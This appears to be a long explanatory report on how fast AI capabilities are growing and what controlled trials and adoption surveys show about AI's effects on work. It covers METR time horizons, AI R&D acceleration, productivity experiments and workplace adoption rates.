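METR found in its first paper, in March 2025, that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With newer models it has doubled about every four months, which means it grows eightfold in a year instead of about threefold. By 2026 the tests were becoming too easy. METR (2026) released a revised set of tasks in January, but it still had few tasks hard enough for the newest models, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

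In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer, though METR had to estimate how long those would take. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

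One reanalysis suggests that the trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizon estimates could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but if horizons double every four months, an error of that size shifts the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about five months.

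Another reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), gives less support for extrapolating the trend. It compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two minutes, but beyond half an hour difficulty rose steadily. The early increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

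### How "AI 2027" turned the trend into dates

*AI 2027* used the time-horizon trend to date each step in its scenario. In it, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027. It then speeds up AI research so much that AI surpasses the best human researchers by September and everyone at nearly everything by the end of the year.

The dates depend on whether doublings get faster. Suppose AI's horizon is one hour and AI could replace programmers at 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. Reaching that threshold requires 11 doublings, which take 44 months at four months each. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all 11 take 27 months, and infinitely many would take only 40. These curves are hard to tell apart with only a few years of data. It is also unknown whether 2,000 hours is the right threshold, which is one reason the scenario's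 team now gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers.

AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Newspapers had reported an earlier postponement, but the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says their reports contained substantial errors.

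By the middle of 2026, the team judged that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. It had placed China's consolidation of its AI projects and the public's attention to AI too early, but it was roughly right about the automation of coding. A forecast that shifts by more than a year within a few months is a poor guide to any particular date. But the revised forecasts so far still put the arrival of the automated coder within this decade, and the scenario has been much closer to events than a forecast of slow technical progress would have been.

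### Combining many tests

A benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks for AI, becomes less useful for comparing models as their scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% unless it has memorized the answer key. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

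The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, gets around this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. It uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different tests:

expected score on a benchmark = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The calculation finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known results. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this method can score a model that has taken only some of the benchmarks.

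In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on its index of AI capability, five points above the previous best, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. Since September 2024 the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Anthropic's latest internal model scored well above Fable 5.2 on the company's version of the index, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

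The index can show whether progress is speeding up, but its points don't correspond to any set amount of economic value. A ten-point gain might mean that an AI no longer needs constant supervision, or it might come from better answers to exam questions that no employer would pay for.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is much closer to paid work. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than about 11 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

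Anthropic reported the 41.3% success rate when it announced Fable 5.2, along with rates of about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The ratio of successes to failures rose from about 1:40 to 7:10 in 13 months. If it rose by the same factor again, AI would succeed on 95% of the projects by the end of 2027. That projection uses only two data points, and the remaining projects are probably the hardest. Still, an accurate assessment in October 2025 that AI could do almost no freelance work unaided would have been badly wrong a year later.

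Models seem to do worse on work inside a particular organisation. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index. These results are compatible with the freelance ones, because a freelancer gets a written brief from a client who has already decided what to ask for, while an employee often has to work out what is needed and knows why colleagues rejected the same idea last year.

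### Work that a computer can check

AI has made its most dramatic progress in mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared the same month. In papers dated 4 December, OpenAI presented an internal model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

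Both the VP ≠ VNP proofs and the main result on the Poincaré conjecture have versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Such checks help verify results and train models. During reinforcement learning, an AI can attempt millions of problems, and a checker can reward correct answers without a person reading any of them. The same approach works for software that has to pass tests.

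These proofs show that AI can do more than rearrange what people had already worked out. They also show that time horizons understate AI's best performance, because human experts had failed for decades to solve some of the problems. But the proofs are evidence only about work with an exact standard of success. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

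Most work in a modern economy produces output that no program can check. A court or a customer decides, sometimes years later, whether a lawyer's advice or a new product was any good. One of the most important unknowns in the dispute is therefore how far the skills AI learns on checkable problems carry over to other work. The rise in the Remote Labor Index suggests that they carry over to some extent, because the index includes work such as architectural drawings, and no program can decide whether a client would accept those.

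### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI writes most of the code at the leading companies, but this doesn't show how much faster AI is improving. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. More code can simply mean longer programs, and a researcher who writes code in an hour may still wait a week for an experiment to finish.

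In September 2026 Anthropic proposed tracking how much of its research AI performs. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that the company wants to distinguish AI that collaborates with people from AI that leads, for example by choosing the direction of research. This is a better measure than lines of code, but it tracks who does the work rather than how fast the models improve.

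METR tried to estimate the pace directly. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main findings:

| Question | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| How much faster are Anthropic's models improving than before October 2025? | about 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |
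| How much faster on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index? | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| How much faster if models from all developers count? | 1.4 times |
| How much of the current acceleration comes from AI? | perhaps 80% |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that most influenced METR's conclusions, to avoid helping competitors. METR took no payment, but outsiders have to trust its judgement. The published figures also cover only well-specified tasks, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model.

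In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the report expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

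Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks a doubling implies an enormous change in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Capability grows through computation as well as algorithms. If computation grew at its old rate, algorithms must have improved roughly 2 to 3 times as fast as before.
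2. Algorithms come from researchers and experiments. If both matter equally, progress rises with the square root of researchers' speed, so researchers must be working 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported being about 12 times as fast with AI. That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them, as METR's earlier trial with software developers showed. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, wording and coarse answer options.

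*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a lower figure from a small experiment on a narrower question. METR randomly gave people one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and asked them to make a program for training AI run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment compared one AI with another rather than with no AI, and it measured success by how fast the program ran.

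AI's share of the acceleration is in dispute as well. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it, but companies also use chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which:

progress in software = constant × labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If AI doubled what researchers could do and Anthropic also doubled the chips for their experiments, progress would double, and the chips would account for nearly half of the increase. Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50% after allowing for extra research computing. The split depends partly on how it is defined, because faster researchers have more ideas to test, which gives the company a reason to buy more chips.

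Even a real doubling need not lead to an explosion. Tom Davidson, whose models of explosive growth include this feedback, now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he did before (*Updates from METR report*, Davidson, 2026). He is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips, which would require software to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. AI has roughly doubled the pace without running out of computing power for experiments, so the strictest bottlenecks economists proposed look wrong, but shortages could still appear later.

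Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the same assessment more dramatically, saying a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes each improvement in AI will keep speeding up the next. However, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, though it found a substantial improvement on tasks that can be checked.

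### Benchmarks and jobs

A time horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work in an ordinary job. METR gives its contractors little background, so the human times it measures are closer to a new employee's or freelancer's than to those of someone who knows the project. The tasks are mostly about software, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. AI performance was also substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

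A 50% success rate also doesn't show which tasks an AI can do reliably. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that knew which tasks GPT-5 always completed could safely hand those over, but one that didn't would have to check everything. The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps. If a job has 20 steps and an AI gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole job without an error only 36% of the time, though an AI that can notice and correct its own mistakes does better.

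Companies' own records suggest that AI performs much better on tests than in daily work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, all at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as either company's.

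If horizons on real work also doubled every four months, a factor of 33 would amount to a delay of about 20 months, which would do little to weaken the case for the San Francisco Consensus. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October 2026, so the gap was widening. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend. However, AI should be easiest to use in workplaces like OpenAI, so if the gap keeps growing there, it is probably growing faster elsewhere.

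### Chips, power, money and consent

Computation can't keep growing exponentially forever, because it requires building chips and supplying electricity. About 32,000 chips could complete 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, using 45 megawatts, if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and drew 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. Those are roughly the figures for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022.

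In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by 2030, with electricity and chip production as the tightest limits. Such a run would use 2,000 times as much computation as one of 10²⁶ operations. With the same chips and the same 90 days, it would need 64 million chips and 90 gigawatts, nearly a fifth of average US electricity use. The real requirement would be much lower, because newer chips are far more efficient and developers can train for longer. According to the scaling formula, the 2,000-fold increase would remove only about two-thirds of the avoidable loss.

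Money has not been the main constraint so far. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. That last rate can't continue for long. From a hypothetical $100 billion a year, revenue growing that fast would exceed world output in less than three and a half years. Unless the economy itself starts growing explosively, revenue growth must slow, and growth in spending on computers must slow with it.

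Communities can also refuse data centres. By CNBC's count, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures about them in ten states on 3 November 2026, and sided against data centres in nearly every one. Opponents object to higher electricity bills, water use and pollution. Companies can build elsewhere, but finding new sites and connecting them to the grid takes time, and a delay of a few months matters for a forecast of superintelligence within two or three years.

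AI companies might also slow down on purpose. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories pause at agreed levels of loss until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan prefers a broader set of measures, partly because a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning on smaller models. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement. A delay of six weeks would barely change any of the forecasts, but an agreement among the leading companies could delay superintelligence by years even if every technical trend held.

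## Controlled experiments on AI and work

In most experiments, people finish tasks faster with AI, sometimes in less than half the time. The time saved is a much smaller share of a person's whole job. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI. Nearly all of these experiments tested AI as an assistant, whereas the San Francisco forecasts depend on AI that does the whole job.

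In a randomised trial, chance decides who may use AI. People with and without access should otherwise be similar on average, so a difference in their results is probably due to the AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) distinguishes laboratory trials, which isolate an effect under controlled conditions, from field trials, which take place in real workplaces and are a better guide to ordinary work.

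### Trials of AI assistants

The first experiments used short tasks. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and let half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and the quality of their writing rose by 18%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023).

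For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server. Programmers with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes the others took. Only 35 people in each group finished, and the true saving could plausibly be from 21% to 89%. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sells Copilot.

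The effect was smaller in ordinary programming work. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui and colleagues combined trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group in 2023. On tasks that suited the AI, such as inventing and marketing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality, as one of the researchers reported in the newsletter One Useful Thing. The researchers also set a business problem designed to mislead the AI. On that problem, 84.5% of consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and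 70.6% in the two groups that had it, according to Business Data Solutions' *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026).

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the best-known workplace study, followed 5,172 customer-support workers while a software company gradually introduced an assistant based on GPT-3. Managers chose who got it first instead of assigning it at random, and those workers were already faster than the rest, so the researchers compared each worker's record before and after getting the tool with the records of colleagues who did not yet have it. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour, and less skilled and less experienced workers resolved 30% more. The most skilled gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

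Both camps can find support in the details. The productivity gain appeared in the first month, grew a little in the second and then stayed level, so it was a one-off rise like the one from the light bulb. But access spread quickly within the company, from an average of 5% of a team in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021, although only two people were training the staff.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, ran a randomised trial in a similar job at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Workers with an AI assistant finished chats sooner and got better ratings, but just as many customers came back within three days with the same problem. The top fifth of workers got worse ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers came back. These workers spent more time away from each conversation, perhaps because the tool disrupted a routine that already worked well.

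### Developers who were slower with AI

METR's 2025 trial tested people who had much less to learn from an AI. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers of large open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and improve. The programs averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for five years on average.

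Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, AI could not improve the result just by producing longer code or splitting one task into several. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When they used AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor.

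| Estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers were free to ignore the AI, so it could slow them down only if they used it when it didn't help. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They spent less of their time writing code and more of it instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They also knew things about their programs that nobody had written down, and the slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may help explain why it felt faster.

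The trial had only 16 participants, so the true slowdown could be anywhere from 2 to 39%. Becker and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial's most lasting finding may be how badly people judge the effect of AI on their own speed. People can err in either direction. Peng's freelancers underestimated the benefit, guessing that Copilot had raised their productivity by 35% when it had more than doubled their speed.

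### A follow-up without a proper comparison

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include the possibility that AI made no difference.

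METR considers these figures very weak evidence, because some developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made recruiting harder. Among those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

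Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest. AI then saves 20% of the total time. If the developer leaves those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably too low, and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to say how long a task had taken.

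Large companies can avoid the recruitment problem by studying all their employees, but they lose the benefits of random assignment. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft between January and April 2026. Some started using Claude Code or Copilot CLI, which can carry out several steps of a programming job on their own. These engineers already had older AI tools, but got about 24% more changes accepted into Microsoft's software than they would have without the new ones. However, the engineers chose whether to use the new tools, and an accepted change can be large or trivial.

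The wider research on programming has not produced a single estimate of AI's effect on productivity. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found that studies used 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, with a typical study using five. They conclude that AI can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

### Agents and whole firms

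Alibaba has also tested an AI agent that talks to customers itself. In August 2024, Wang, Zhu and colleagues randomly assigned 647 customer-service workers either to supervise the agent or to work without it (*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, 2026). The agent took only standard questions, which made up 5.8% of the 680,676 chats. If it had difficulty, the worker took over.

| How the agent's chats ended | Share | Length compared with similar human chats |
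|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35% | 65% shorter |
| Worker chose to step in | 12% | 10% longer |
| Software handed over a question the agent couldn't solve | 44% | 19% longer |
| Software handed over an unhappy customer | 9% | 41% longer |

Handovers used up much of the time the agent saved. Overall, the standard chats became 17% shorter, and customers rated them 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale. The 17% figure probably understates the labour saved, because a chat that the agent finished alone needed little of a worker's time, however long it lasted. But the agent finished only 3,874 chats alone, about 0.6% of all the chats in the data, which include those of workers who didn't have the agent.

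*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) tested, in an experiment on 515 start-ups, whether whole firms gain more from AI if they know where to use it. All the firms received technical training and access to leading AI models (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). About half, chosen at random, also studied how other companies had reorganised around AI, while the rest attended general workshops on entrepreneurship.

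The firms that studied reorganisation found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5% less outside investment, and their demand for labour did not change. These results support the Washington Consensus's argument, drawn from the history of electricity, that the gains come from reorganising. They also suggest that some firms can learn to reorganise within weeks rather than the decades that factory engineers needed.

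Start-ups are an easy case, though, because they have few old procedures to replace. Only about a third of these start-ups had any revenue, according to Buteau, so nearly doubling revenue may not have taken many sales. The revenue gains were also largest among the top tenth of firms. An insurance company with 20,000 employees might learn as much from the same case studies but take years to act on them.

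### From a task to a worker to a firm

Suppose AI saves 30% of the time on some tasks, and those tasks take up a fifth of a person's working week. This saves 6% of the whole week (0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06). The person can then do about 6.4% more work in the same hours, since 1 ÷ 0.94 is 1.064. The table extends the calculation to the firm, using invented shares.

| Measured against | Saving | Assumption |
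|---|---|---|
| Time on the tasks AI helps with | 30% | |
| The worker's total time | 6% | These tasks are a fifth of the job |
| The firm's wage bill | 3% | Half of all wages go to such workers |
| The firm's total costs | 1.8% | Wages are 60% of costs |

If every firm made this saving over ten years, Hulten's theorem implies that productivity would grow just under 0.2 percentage points a year faster. A large effect in a trial is therefore compatible with the Washington Consensus.

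The Alibaba agent is a real example of the first step. It saved 17% of the time on 5.8% of chats, or about 1% of all chat time. But the measured saving across all chats was 3.2%, mainly because workers with the agent gave more attention to their other customers, whose chats became 1.8% shorter. Multiplying the saving on a task by that task's share of the work can therefore miss benefits elsewhere in the job.

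The firm's output may grow by less than the calculated amount. Workers may use the time they save to take a break or to polish work that was already good enough. Even if they produce more, the next step in the process may not keep up. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data that the software company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the failures per accepted change had all grown several times faster than their output.

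Baily and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. This doesn't rule out savings from AI, because competition can force firms to pass their savings on to customers.

A firm's higher sales can overstate how much AI adds to the economy. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, ran experiments with millions of users at an online retailer. AI raised sales by up to 16.3% in some parts of the business and had no detectable effect in others, depending on how much it added to what the firm already did. Some of the extra sales may have come from rival shops, in which case national output rose by less than the retailer's sales.

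The inputs to this calculation can also change quickly. If AI could help with four-fifths of a job instead of one-fifth, and saved 60% of the time spent on those tasks instead of 30%, the worker would save 48% of their total working time and could produce nearly twice as much. That gain would be far larger than most firms in these studies have seen, but the job would still require a person.

### When AI does the whole job

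Amdahl's law limits how much an AI assistant can speed up a job, because its user still has to explain the task and check the results. Once AI can do the job without supervision, that limit disappears, and a firm can add AI workers without hiring anyone.

The support workers whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied resolved about two issues an hour before they had AI. If they earned $20 an hour, each issue would cost $10 in wages. Making them 15% more productive would lower that to $8.70. An AI that could resolve the same issue alone for $1 of computing would cut the cost by 90%. The study measured the savings from helping workers, but it provides almost no information about the savings from having AI do the work alone.

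Supporters of the San Francisco Consensus can therefore accept every result from these trials without changing their forecast. They have better evidence in tests where AI works alone, such as the Remote Labor Index. In the Alibaba experiment, chats were 65% shorter when the agent finished them alone, but longer than usual when a person had to take over. The agent could finish only about a third of its chats, even though Alibaba had given it only the easiest 5.8%. A firm can't remove the worker until the AI can handle nearly all the difficult cases too, or hand them to somebody else at little cost.

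### Results that are out of date when they appear

Trials take so long to run and publish that the AI systems they test are usually obsolete by the time other economists use the results. The customer-support study used data from 2020 and 2021 and appeared in a leading economics journal in 2025. The consulting experiment tested GPT-4 in 2023 and appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026). METR's first trial of developers ended in June 2025. If AI time horizons have doubled every four months since then, they are now more than 20 times as long.

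Newer AI does not always produce larger measured gains. Copilot saved freelancers 56% of their time in 2022, but the much better models of 2025 slowed METR's developers down. The kind of task and the worker's experience mattered more than the age of the model. Findings about people, such as their poor judgement of their own speed, may stay true longer than findings about what AI can do.

As AI becomes more useful, researchers have more trouble finding people who will work without it. METR's options for dealing with this include paying participants more, running shorter trials and setting everyone the same task. Its later experiment with Claude Fable 5 avoided the problem by giving the comparison group an older model, but this design can't measure how much more people produce with AI than without it.

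## How far AI has spread and what has happened to jobs

In the spring of 2026, 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but they used it in only about 6% of all working hours. Overall employment shows no sign of mass displacement. The clearest change is among workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in other occupations. Economists disagree about how much of that gap AI caused.

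### Why adoption figures range from 25% to 90%

The highest estimate of AI use at work is more than three times the lowest, although most of the estimates are for the same country within the same 12 months.

| Estimate | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | October 2026 |
| 45% | US workers who use generative AI for their job | Spring 2026 |
| 56% | US firms in one company's payment records that bought an AI product that month | September 2026 |
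| 78% | US workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | November 2025 |
| Nearly 90% | Survey respondents in 97 countries whose organisation regularly uses AI for something | May to June 2026 |

The lowest figure comes from the Census Bureau, which sends its survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. This figure counts every firm equally, whether it employs three people or 30,000. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but more than half of all employees work for the 0.9% of firms with at least 250. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, thinks surveys probably disagree mainly because they count different things.

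Suppose a town has nine shops with 10 employees each and one factory with 910. Only the factory uses AI, and 300 of its workers use it themselves. An economist could then correctly report that 10% of the town's firms use AI, that 30% of its workers use it, or that 91% of its workers have an employer that uses it.

Firm size explains only part of the range, though. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses the Census answers to estimate that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Even the weighted figure is far below the 78% from executives. Executives may know more about AI use in their firms than whoever fills in the Census form, or they may feel some pressure to report it.

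The survey's wording also affects how many firms report using AI. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) recounts that until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 10% of firms said yes. When the Bureau asked about any business function, the figure rose to about 18%. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that an executive order in October 2026 required the Bureau to ask firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The first two results after that change were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

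The two remaining figures describe unusual groups of firms. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026, but *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that the data cover only businesses whose payments go through the financial company Ramp. The figure of nearly 90% comes from a McKinsey survey in which 36% of respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

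### How much people use it

Having tried AI is much more common than relying on it. The table combines several American surveys from between spring and August 2026.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| People who use generative AI at work or at home | 62% |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39% |
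| Employees who use AI at work every day | 16% |
| Working hours that generative AI assists | 6.3% |
| Working hours that it saves | 2.2% |

The first row comes from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, and the second and fifth from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. The other rows come from a quarterly survey of working-age adults by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The St. Louis Fed publishes their results in FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* and FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*.

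If workers spent all the time they saved producing more, output would be about 2.2% higher than without AI. The share of hours saved was 1.6% in 2024, so it has grown by roughly a third of a percentage point a year. That would fit comfortably within the Washington Consensus. But these figures rely on workers' own estimates, which METR's trial of programmers showed can be very wrong.

The survey also doesn't measure AI that works without people. An agent that does a whole job alone adds nothing to the count of assisted hours, and workers who lost their jobs to AI are no longer among the employed people who answer these questions. Low figures for assisted hours are therefore good evidence that AI assists with little work, but only weakly suggest that it has replaced few workers.

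In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call current AI use "widespread but shallow". They asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which of those they used AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but AI use did not exceed 70% among the people doing any single task. Even people with nearly identical jobs differ a lot in their use of AI. Workers who have used AI for longer use it for more tasks, which suggests that learning to use it at all is the main hurdle. If so, existing users will use AI for more tasks even if nobody new starts.

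Very few workplaces have reorganised around AI. Gallup found that 49% of American employees said their organisation had adopted AI. Of those, 65% said it had made them more productive, but only 14%, or about 7% of all employees, strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

Management makes a large difference to whether people use AI. In Brookings' *Why is the U.S. outpacing European countries in AI adoption?* (2026), Bick and Blandin report that 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026, compared with 32% in six European countries. Differences in the mix of workers and firms explain between a third and a half of this gap. Most of the rest disappears once Bick and Blandin account for how well firms are run and whether managers provide AI tools and encourage people to use them. Because the technology was equally available in the US and Europe, these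 findings support the Washington argument that diffusion depends on organisations.

### What AI companies' chat logs add

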